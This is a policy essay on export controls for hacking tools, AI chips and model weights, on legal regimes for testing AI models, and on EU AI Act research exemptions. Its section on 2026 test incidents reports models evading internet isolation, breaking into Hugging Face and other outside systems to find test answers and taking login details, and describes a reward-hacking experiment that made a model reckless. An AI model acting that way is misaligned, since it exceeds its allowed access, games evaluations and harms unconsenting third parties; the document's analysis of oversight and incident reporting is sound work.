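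The control covers the systems that create, deliver or command intrusion software, and the know-how for developing such software. It does not cover the software itself, as the law firm Akin explains in *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*. If it did, a traveller with an infected laptop might count as an exporter. A company that sells a police force a console for breaking into phones, however, would need a licence for the console.

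Security researchers objected most to the control on know-how. To convince a company that a flaw is serious, a researcher often has to show how an attacker could exploit it, and that explanation is very close to instructions for developing intrusion software. If the company were in another country, the researcher would need a licence to warn it. Emergency teams responding to a live attack had a similar problem, because they exchange analyses across borders within hours and a licence can take weeks.

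In May 2015 BIS proposed to require licences for every destination except Canada. It received almost 300 comments, which it summarises in *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many commenters said that the wording covered far more than its drafters intended, and that the part on know-how could cripple legitimate research. There was already some sign of this abroad. Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo that year because it was unsure how Japan's version of the control applied. Researchers at the contest win prizes for flaws that they then report to the manufacturers.

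The United States dropped the proposal and returned to the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate the control. In December 2017 the members narrowed the control on tools to "command and control" systems and left out products that only deliver ordinary software updates. They also excluded know-how exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it or analysing it with them, and for "cyber incident response", which means sharing the information needed to deal with an attack.

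### The American licence exception

The 2017 notes exempt know-how but not tools, which security firms also need to send abroad. BIS therefore created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which has been in force since March 2022 and allows most exports of the controlled items without an application. *§ 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* in the eCFR sets out its limits, which depend mainly on who receives the items.

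| Recipient | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in an embargoed country such as Cuba or Iran | No |
| Government bodies in countries of security or proliferation concern, such as China, Russia and Saudi Arabia | No, apart from some incident and investigation work in places such as Israel and Taiwan |
| Private recipients in China, Russia and some other countries | Only for disclosure and incident response, or when most of these items go to banks, insurers, hospitals or subsidiaries of US companies |
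| Most other recipients | Yes |

The definition of a government body includes state research institutes, state-owned telephone companies and anyone acting on a government's behalf, so an intelligence service can't get around the limit by ordering through a contractor. The exception makes no general allowance for disclosure to these bodies, but the 2017 note still applies to know-how. An American researcher may explain a flaw to a Chinese ministry that runs the affected software, but may not send the ministry a controlled attack tool.

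Another condition applies to every recipient, including friendly governments. Exporters lose the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without permission from the system's owner or operator. This distinguishes security testers, whose clients have agreed to the attack, from spyware sellers, whose customers spy on people without their consent. It is a better test of purpose than asking whether the work is "research". AI developers that give only vetted security workers access to their models are trying to make much the same distinction.

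An exporter who is deceived can still send a tool to the wrong person. BIS may ask for information about know-how exported under the 2017 note, but nobody has to report such an export in advance. Even an honest disclosure can help an attacker. Since September 2021, Chinese law has required makers of network products to report flaws to a government ministry within two days of learning of them. A foreign researcher who warns a Chinese manufacturer may therefore also inform the Chinese state before a repair exists. Staying silent is usually worse, because it leaves the manufacturer's customers exposed.

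### What spyware sellers did

The best-known spyware cases have depended on the choice of country and on export licences that officials could have refused. Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold spyware to dozens of governments. After its internal emails leaked in 2015, it emerged that Italy had let it export under a single broad licence, which Italy withdrew in 2016. Greece admitted in 2022 that it had licensed the sale of Predator, a phone spyware made by the Intellexa group, to Madagascar. Israel's defence ministry approved exports of Pegasus, the spyware of the Israeli company NSO Group.

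The case of FinFisher, a Munich company, is closer to a pretext. German prosecutors charged four of its former managers in 2023 with supplying spyware to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence. According to the charges, the managers ran the contract through a Bulgarian company and named Turkey's customs authority as the customer. If that is true, they disguised the buyer and the route, and did not need to claim a research or security purpose.

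There is also decent evidence of companies relocating. Tal Dilian, the founder of Intellexa, moved his business from Cyprus to Greece after Cypriot police began investigating a surveillance van he had shown to a journalist in 2019. When the United States sanctioned the group in 2024, it named companies in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia. A group with subsidiaries in several countries can apply for a licence wherever officials are most willing to grant one. It can be hard to tell whether a particular move was meant to escape export controls, a police inquiry or bad publicity.

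None of these cases depended on the exemptions for disclosure and incident response, and the Hacking Team and FinFisher sales began before those exemptions existed. The exemptions would be of limited use to spyware companies, which mainly sell working systems to governments, since the 2017 note covers only know-how. A broker of undisclosed flaws would have more to gain, because they could describe a sale to an attacker as a report to someone who will fix the flaw. That would be illegal, but brokers don't have to declare such sales, so the lack of prominent cases is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

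### Chips and model weights

American export controls on AI fall mainly on chips. The exemption for fundamental research is of little help here, because it doesn't cover hardware.

For several years, however, Chinese companies could apparently rent computing on American AI chips that they were not allowed to buy. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that supplying computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or know-how. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that imports of American AI chips then rose sharply in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where data centres supplied computing to customers in China. The companies needed no pretext, because the rules as BIS had explained them did not seem to cover renting.

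A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips that will serve such customers on a large scale. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", about what 760 Nvidia H100 chips supply. The requirement depends on that amount and on where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters, not on how the customer uses the computing, so describing a training run as research would not obviously help. BIS also maintains that such large rentals have been illegal since 2023. WilmerHale points out that the agency had lobbied for a law giving it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power.

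The same rule requires licences for chips going to five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, but exempts recipients with American headquarters. In return, BIS gets monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The reports at least leave a record, but they can't show where a chip goes later, which is one reason for proposals to track chips.

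BIS has taken the opposite course on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. In January 2025 it announced a control on the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that this control left out any model whose weights were already widely available. The control also left out secret models weaker than the best public one, so one company could have freed its competitors' weights by publishing its own. In May 2025 the government announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the entry for weights.

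### China's draft of October 2026

China's commerce and science ministries proposed on 16 October 2026 to add 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. The proposal would ban exports of some, including AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government systems. It would require a licence for others, including the core technology of very large models and AI that finds software flaws. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists three alternative tests for a very large model: at least 10^26 training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers), or a place in the world's top ten for certain capabilities.

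Under the draft, any of the 23 technologies falls outside the controls once it enters the public domain, for instance through an academic paper or an open-source release. Developers who want to release a new technology as open source could get automatic approval if it needs a licence. The ministry described this as allowing export almost as soon as the exporter reports it, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, a Chinese technology news report. Banned technologies do not qualify for automatic approval.

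Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an app or an online connection, because the weights would stay in China, but installing the model on servers abroad would count as an export. The ministry said the controls would keep dangerous technology from hostile groups while protecting international scientific exchange. The open-source exemption also suits Chinese developers, which have won users around the world by giving their weights away. Chinese solar manufacturers have less need of that strategy, and the same draft gives solar technology no such exemption, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) observes.

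The list was still a proposal in early December, but a temporary requirement to register exports of the same technologies has applied since the day of the announcement. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases. IT之家 cites a state media account that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing within a week.

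ChinaTalk also says companies have an incentive to publish large models before the list becomes final, because anything public by then will be exempt. It counted four Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters and none that had reached 10^26 operations. Companies may also hurry for commercial reasons, so a single release shortly before a deadline would be weak evidence that a company was trying to use the exemption.

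### Whether publication can defeat a control

In the early 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon under its export rules. Supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, printed its source code in books, which they could legally export, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into working software. The government dropped most of these export controls in 2000. This was probably a good result, because similar encryption now protects banking and private messages everywhere.

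BIS later removed some publicly available encryption software from its rules, reasoning in *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) that controls would achieve nothing because anyone could already download it. That is hard to dispute for software already on the internet, but it is a weaker argument for letting someone publish it there in the first place.

Publishing model weights carries higher stakes than publishing most scientific papers, because a paper's reader still needs skill, equipment and often months of work to repeat what it describes, while someone who downloads weights has the finished model and needs only the computers to run it. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reports that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. If a government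 wants to keep a capability like that from foreign attackers, it makes little sense to require a licence for private sales but let the developer give the weights to everybody.

American law already makes an exception for computer files that are ready to use for making a gun, which remain under export control even after someone posts them online. A similar rule for AI would leave papers free and cover only the weights of models above some level of capability. But gun files still circulate widely, and the rule would be no easier to enforce for weights. It might also be challenged as unconstitutional. In 1999 an American appeals court held that requiring a license to publish encryption code violated free speech, although it later withdrew that decision to rehear the case.

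There is a good case for keeping the exemption. Outside researchers can examine open weights for faults that the developer missed or chose not to disclose, and defenders in poorer countries can use them without paying an American company. Without the exemption, licensing officers would have to judge thousands of papers and programs, most of them harmless. Publication is also a poor cover for covert development because it shows the work to everyone, including rivals and regulators. A secret programme would have to claim the exemption by promising to publish later, and a government could limit that by setting a deadline after which unpublished work loses the exemption.

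Requiring developers to notify officials before first releasing a very capable model, as China now appears to do, would give officials time to object and would burden honest developers little if approval were really automatic. But a notice requirement can become a licensing requirement once officials start to delay or refuse approval, and developers may hold back before that happens. Moonshot and Tencent have reduced the hacking abilities of their recent models, and Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba launched its latest flagship without releasing the weights, although it may also have had commercial reasons.

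## Security testing of AI models: who may provoke the danger

To find out whether an AI model can do something dangerous, a tester usually has to get it to do that thing. Testing the public version mostly measures its safeguards, because the developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests and runs separate filters, called classifiers, that block many of the requests it doesn't refuse. A thief who stole the model's weights could run it without the filters. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore tests for dangerous capabilities without the classifiers. It sometimes also uses "helpful-only" versions that lack the usual safety training, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

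Some experiments make a model more dangerous. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic describes deliberately training a model on 80 faulty exercises that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model would then attack other organisations' computers and give advice on bioweapons if that helped it complete a task. A second AI model simulated the outside world, so the attacks reached nobody. The researchers learned that cheating in training can make a model reckless in other situations, which they could hardly have shown without making a reckless model. Someone who wanted such a model for real attacks could have started in much the same way.

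Under the American export exception for hacking tools, a tester differs from an offender in having the consent of the target's owner. But consent doesn't help a tester when the output itself is illegal, as with sexual abuse images of children.

### The British law on child abuse images

British law forbids anyone to make or possess child sexual abuse images, including ones that AI generates. Developers and child protection groups therefore could not test directly whether a model would produce them, and most companies relied on indirect and imperfect methods, according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks such material online, pointed out in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that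 a tester who got a model to produce an image, even by accident, would have committed a crime. Yet a company could lawfully release an image model without knowing whether it would make such images.

The government's Crime and Policing Bill made it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI model adapted to produce abuse images. At first, it let ministers authorise tests only to investigate such models. In November 2025 ministers proposed a wider power. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that this power covers any technology, including an ordinary commercial model, that might produce abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images of people who have not consented. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that without the change testers "could be liable to prosecution", as Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025)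 records. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026).

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers make regulations that give a defence to the people they authorise to test, but it doesn't itself permit anyone to do so. AISI expects a small number of authorised testers, such as AI developers and charities, and the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* gives the Internet Watch Foundation as an example.

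The Act allows a tester to investigate whether somebody made or adapted a technology to produce illegal material, or to test whether it can produce such material. The regulations can provide a defence to the offence of adapting a model as well as to that of making the images, so they could protect a tester who altered a model to see how easily an offender might do so, as long as the alteration was part of a test.

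The Act does not limit how many images a tester may make or how long they may keep them, but ministers can set such limits as conditions of an authorisation, which they can also suspend or withdraw. They may charge fees to fund supervision and make breaking a condition an offence punishable by a fine. This is a light penalty compared with the five years in prison that the Act sets for possessing an adapted model, although a tester who ignored the authorisation altogether would presumably lose the defence. AISI and the Home Office are consulting experts on detailed safeguards to keep material from leaking, set the limits of each test and protect researchers' wellbeing.

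Parliament has to approve the regulations but does not vote on individual testers. The government's reason is that testers and technical conditions will change, and a slow procedure could leave gaps in testing. This is sensible, but it lets ministers choose the testers, write most of the conditions and check that testers follow them. Section 111 doesn't require ministers to publish the testers' names.

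The power came into force on 29 June 2026, but testers have no defence until ministers make the regulations. Ministers seem not to have made any by early December, so a tester who produced an illegal image would apparently still have been breaking the law. The official text of the Act also showed the new offence on adapted models as not yet in force.

When that offence begins, members of the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ will have their own defence for acts within their agencies' functions. So will online safety staff at the media regulator, Ofcom. None of them will need a minister's authorisation. If prosecuted, they would have to prove their purpose, but the Act does not require them to declare the work beforehand.

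The testing exemption would be hard to use as a pretext, because an offender would need a minister's approval and would have to work under supervision. Diversion is more plausible. An employee of an honest tester could copy images or an altered model, which is why the conditions on leaks matter so much. The exemption allows testing but doesn't require it, and some campaigners said the plan did not go far enough, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. AISI acknowledges that tests before release can't fully prevent misuse, especially when offenders run models on their own computers.

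The European Union amended the AI Act in 2026 to ban AI systems that make child abuse images or sexual images of people without their consent. The Act generally exempts testing done before a system reaches the market, so this testing would not normally break the ban. But the Act does not override national criminal law, under which making a child abuse image can still be a crime whatever the reason. EU rules that took effect in August 2026 also require proactive testing of models, according to ITPro's *Reports*. A developer could therefore have a duty to check whether its model can make child abuse images but no clear right to try generating them, which is the most direct test. Testing for nude images of adults is easier, because a volunteer can agree to be the subject.

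### Less restricted models for vetted organisations

AI companies make similar exceptions to their own rules. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two versions of one underlying model, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Anybody can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic confirmed in August that the previous version of Mythos, Mythos 5, ran without cyber safeguards.

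OpenAI's equivalent for security work is Trusted Access for Cyber. When it opened in February 2026, individuals could join by verifying their identity, and companies could request access for whole teams. OpenAI has since said that it may limit its more permissive models for customers whose use it can't see, such as those who have arranged for it not to keep their data. Without that data, OpenAI might be unable to tell in an investigation whether a customer had repaired a network or attacked one.

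There is a good case for these programmes. A hospital's security team needs to know how an intruder could get into its records, and a filter that keeps this information from criminals will often keep it from the hospital too. A company can also approve a customer faster than most licensing offices could. But the same company writes the rule, grants the exceptions, monitors how customers use them and earns money from the customers it approves. It may also have to decide whether a competitor qualifies.

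Outsiders check the models. ITPro cites a British minister who said that only Britain and the United States had access to frontier models before release. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to review particular incidents at both companies. But checking what a vetted customer does with a less restricted model after approval is mostly left to the company and the customer.

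Anthropic tightened its conditions for outside testers in August 2026. Every organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to working without internet access by default and to confirming before each evaluation that the test environment is sealed. Testers should also specify which targets are allowed and monitor the model continuously so they can stop a test that goes beyond them. At the end of that month, Anthropic was still preparing similar rules for partners that used Mythos 5 for their own security work.

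### The test incidents of 2026

Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had done it during a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. The test ran with the models' refusals reduced and the usual filters off. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

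Other disclosures followed within weeks.

| Whose model | Who ran the test | What the model reached | First public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face, parts of OpenAI's research network and a few accounts on other services | 21 July |
| Anthropic | In three of four cases, Anthropic with the testing firm Irregular | Systems of outside organisations | 30 July for three cases, 9 September for the fourth |
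| Anthropic | AISI | The live internet, where it took unauthorised actions | 4 August |
| Meta | Irregular | An outside service | 6 August |

These were accidents, and nobody has shown that any of the companies was hiding a forbidden programme. In the three cases Anthropic disclosed in July, the company had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left a connection open. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that a configuration error also exposed the outside service in Meta's case. AISI had given the model internet access on purpose, and even a government tester with expert staff did not keep the model within bounds.

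The affected organisations had not agreed to any test. In Anthropic's most serious case, a model took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. An outsider who saw only the victim's records would have struggled to tell this from a crime.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges it missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw a model using the internet without permission. Security staff opened an incident on 5 July after an internal service failed, fixed some of the problems and let the tests resume. Those leading the response did not know how significant the earlier behaviour was. On 19 July an alert led staff to investigate unusual activity, and the next day they connected it to Hugging Face.

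OpenAI already had software that monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. It later found that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had to turn off filters that would have blocked them, but it could have kept the monitoring on. OpenAI now requires this monitoring when its more capable models use tools in tests, and expects staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was false.

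Anthropic found its own incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. SecurityWeek reports that in August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a batch of transcripts that its search had missed. The batch included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no more incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

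One company's disclosure prompted another to look, and preparing for an outside review uncovered a case that the company's own search had missed. This is decent evidence for requiring incident reports even when a test is lawful and nobody meant harm. Without them, an authority can't tell whether a tester's containment works, and an affected organisation may never learn that it needs to change its passwords.

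### What the companies had to report

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic presented its disclosure as a legal duty, and the laws on AI incidents are poorly suited to these cases. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. Most categories of incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but it excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not the deception of OpenAI, so lawyers could argue either way. The public also generally cannot see reports made to the state.

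The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but it is uncertain how far this applies to models that a company does not release. OpenAI says the main model in its incident was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. eWeek reports that Britain had not announced compulsory testing before release. Britain's data protection regulator was monitoring the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, according to UC Today's *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?*. Data protection laws can require an organisation to report a breach of personal data, but that duty often falls on the breached organisation, which may not know about the breach.

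Voluntary disclosure worked fairly well this time. OpenAI informed Hugging Face, told the makers of the faulty software about the flaws, and published a technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own investigation the same day. But Hugging Face had gone public before OpenAI did, and AI executives were demanding more detail while OpenAI gave no date for its report, as Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes. Anthropic faced less direct pressure, because no affected organisation had contacted it, but it still disclosed its incidents.

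A company that found something similar next year might decide differently, especially if the victim hadn't noticed. A reporting rule could require the tester to inform the owner of any outside system it reaches, and to send the authorities an account that stays confidential until the flaws are fixed. The rule would be more useful if it also covered near misses, such as the internet access that OpenAI staff saw in May.

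### Cryptography research by permission

Tests can also produce knowledge that is dangerous in itself. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they say they told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards for resisting quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

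The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their statement. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

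If the report is accurate, the arrangement would resemble the British one for abuse images, with a few approved people continuing work that others have stopped. But the British power comes from an Act of Parliament, and its regulations will be public. The NSA's restriction would rest on a request, and the public does not know who would be on the team, what it could study or when the restriction would end. There is a precedent from the early 1980s, when American cryptographers could voluntarily send papers to the NSA for review before publication, though some refused.

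There are good reasons to keep this work small for a while. Banks, hospitals and governments need time to replace weak cryptography, and a published method would help attackers at once. The NSA also has the expertise to judge the findings. But it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American networks, so it could want to keep some weaknesses secret for longer than the public would like. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the team was working on repairs or attacks.

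The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A request to two American companies does not bind a developer in China or a criminal group with a capable open model. A long pause could also delay the people who design replacements more than it delays attackers.

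## Research and unreleased models in AI law

Most AI laws regulate products, so it is often unclear what they require of a model that its developer never intends to release, such as the internal prototype in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. The EU's AI Act excludes much research and nearly all work before release. California and New York have passed laws that cover some unreleased models, and a draft US federal law would do the same.

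Most duties under the AI Act begin when a company places a system or model on the market or puts a system into service. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in which the law firm Osborne Clarke marks the July 2026 changes to the Act, shows that both definitions are unchanged. "Placing on the market" means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, either to somebody else or for the developer's own use in the EU. These duties therefore don't begin when a company builds a system but neither supplies it to anyone nor uses it.

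The Act's prohibitions work in much the same way. For example, the 2026 ban on AI systems that make abuse images restricts developers only when they release such a system or put it into service. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) explains that the ban should not stop developers from giving AI systems the general ability to produce images.

### Three provisions on research

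Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The exemption covers finished tools. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions to contemporary AI research* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) gives the example of a university system that analyses cancer images in a laboratory and is not used in treating patients.

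Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system is released, even if the developer's motive is entirely commercial. A company may spend years on a product under this exemption without telling any regulator.

Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which means temporarily trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. Such a test can affect people outside the project, so developers of high-risk systems usually need the participants' consent and the regulator's approval. The July 2026 amendments widened access to such testing from 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

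The third provision is the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63). The Act has separate rules for these models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other developers can build into their own products. The Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 training operations, together with the ability to generate language, images or audio, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). But the definition leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

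One duty seems to begin before a model is released. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. Lawmakers noted in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, that developers can know this before training ends because they have to reserve the computers in advance. This duty is hard to reconcile with a definition that leaves out models still in development. It probably applies only to developers who plan to release the model, so a developer with no such plan could argue that it has nothing to report.

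Articles 2(6) and 2(8) are exclusions from scope, so the Act does not require a laboratory that relies on them to make a declaration to anyone. This also helps the regulator, which would not have time to read a notice about every prototype.

### From a joint project to a product

Suppose that in 2028 a university and a recruitment company build a system that ranks job applicants. The Act's rules on high-risk systems will cover hiring by then, as their new starting date is 2 December 2027, according to Mayer Brown. The university wants to study bias in hiring, and the company hopes to eventually have a product to sell.

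| What the partners do | Does the Act apply? | Who is told under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Train the system on old applications | No, under Article 2(8) | Nobody |
| Run a finished copy on invented applications to study bias | Perhaps not, under Article 2(6) | Nobody |
| Let an employer score real applicants while its recruiters decide as usual | Yes, as a real-world test | The market regulator and the applicants |
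| Use the system to choose the company's own staff | Yes, the company has put it into service | An EU database, the staff and the applicants |
| Give a customer a free trial | Yes, the system is on the market | An EU database and the customer |

The first duties apply at the third step. The company's decision to sell the system, a contract with an investor and a transfer of staff from the university do not trigger any. Until the third step, only the partners know that the project is becoming a product.

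The second step is uncertain because the company hoped for a product from the start, so the partners may not have developed the system solely for science. That may not matter much here, because high-risk status depends on what the developer intends the system for, and a copy that only scores invented people isn't intended for hiring.

Selling the product doesn't make the earlier work unlawful under the Act, but the company must then document how it designed and trained the system, including what data it used. If the researchers kept poor records, the company may have to reconstruct them or repeat part of the work. This gives an honest company some reason to behave as if the rules already applied, but it gives none to a company that plans to keep the system to itself and call it research.

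### What "sole purpose" means

Meszaros and colleagues point out that the exclusion in Article 2(6) applies only if a system is both developed and put into service for scientific purposes, so it doesn't cover a research system that goes into ordinary use. In a harder case, they imagine developers who set out to build a skin cancer detector for a hospital but decide halfway through to finish it purely for research. Read literally, Article 2(6) doesn't cover the detector, even though nobody uses it on patients. Meszaros and colleagues call the position unclear and think it would be illogical to deny the exclusion.

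The two exclusions overlap in this example. Article 2(8) covers the detector during development, whatever its purpose. Once the detector is finished and in use, only Article 2(6) can exempt it, and the developers' original plan may count against them. A project could therefore be outside the Act for years and fall under it on the day the researchers start using their tool, even though the tool is no more dangerous than before.

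Under Recital 25, as reproduced by the AI Act Explorer, the exclusion does not apply if a university buys a commercial diagnostic system and uses it only for research, because the company did not develop the system solely for science. That seems right, since a seller should not be freed from its duties because of how one customer uses its product. The result is harder to justify when the same people develop the system and use it for research.

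Mixed motives are normal in modern research. Meszaros and colleagues note that some public funders require scientists to partner with a company, even for work with no obvious application, and that many researchers can't tell whether their work will be useful. EU law has no common definition of scientific research. An official who read the word "sole" in the research exemption strictly could exclude much of universities' publicly funded work from it.

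A loose reading has risks too. Meszaros and colleagues describe several ways a developer might carry out real-world tests and call them laboratory work. In one, a device in a hospital room records conversations between doctors and patients and sends them to the developer's laboratory, where the system makes predictions that no doctor sees. This may still be a real-world test if the developer designed the system for diagnosis, but it may not be if the device is only checking the data connection. In another, a developer splits a medical system into parts and seeks approval to test only the most harmless one. The cases are hypothetical, and Meszaros and colleagues say such methods would probably break the Act and perhaps data protection law.

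Public bodies could also misuse the research label. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, Constantino and van der Linden (2025) worry about an organisation that runs a harmful system internally "to see what the results would be" and calls that research. Their example is a model that helps decide whom to investigate. An agency that acted on the model's scores would clearly be doing more than research, but the people it investigated could not know that it had used a model to choose them.

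### The case for a broad reading

Researchers, by contrast, complain that the exclusions protect too little. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific freedom, and Kostov (2026) writes that even a law that fully excludes scientific research can appear to protect it insufficiently. This is because the AI Act separates research done solely for science from "product-oriented" research, and only the first kind stays outside the Act once the system is in use.

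AI researchers usually publish their code and models along with their papers, on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that lawmakers did not take account of this practice, and that researchers who present at the main AI conferences could therefore be liable under the Act.

The danger is real but probably smaller than that suggests. Placing a system on the market requires a commercial activity, and a professor who posts a model for colleagues is not usually engaged in one. Article 2(12) also exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, but not high-risk systems, prohibited ones, or those with special transparency duties, such as chatbots and systems that read emotions from faces. The definition of putting into service doesn't mention commercial activity, so a university group that offers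 the public a free online demonstration of an emotion reader could have duties it has never heard of.

Charitable projects may be in a similar position. Meszaros and colleagues mention free tools for predicting disease or responding to disasters. If giving such a tool to a government counts as real-world use, its makers might have to meet the same requirements as a company, or leave this work to companies that can afford to comply.

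It would be best to base the exemption on who uses the system now, and on whom, rather than on what its developers once hoped for. The skin cancer researchers would then be outside the Act, and the agency that secretly tried out its model on real people would be inside it. The words "specifically developed" prevent this, and lawmakers didn't change them in July 2026. The Commission could still partly achieve it through guidance. Interoperable Europe, an EU website, reports that stakeholders have asked for more detail on the research exclusions, especially for pre-clinical research and medical products.

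Meszaros and colleagues also want research projects with private partners to be more open about their arrangements. This would burden scientists less than a narrow definition, and would leave some record of a project before it became a product.

### Using a model without releasing it

Internal deployment is a developer's use of an unreleased AI model inside its own organisation. Employees may use a model this way for a few months before its launch, or indefinitely. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. The most worrying use is in AI research, where a company's strongest model helps design and train its successor. If this greatly speeds up progress, a company could get far ahead of its competitors and regulators without selling anything.

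Companies have good reasons to use models internally. They need to find faults before customers do, and a company that thinks a model is too dangerous to sell should be free to hold it back. A law that treated internal use exactly like a sale would give companies less reason to hold such models back. Some internal uses, such as testing new safeguards, also make later products safer.

In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) concludes that the Act usually applies when a company uses its own AI models internally, but accepts that the question is open. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

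The argument is stronger for AI systems than for the models inside them. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's "own use in the Union", and the Act applies to developers wherever they are based. An American company that gives its Paris office a private coding assistant seems to be doing this. The Act also covers anyone in the EU who uses a system under their own authority, as the Paris office would, and companies abroad if people in the EU use the output. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign company that runs a research system outside the EU and shares the results with its European staff.

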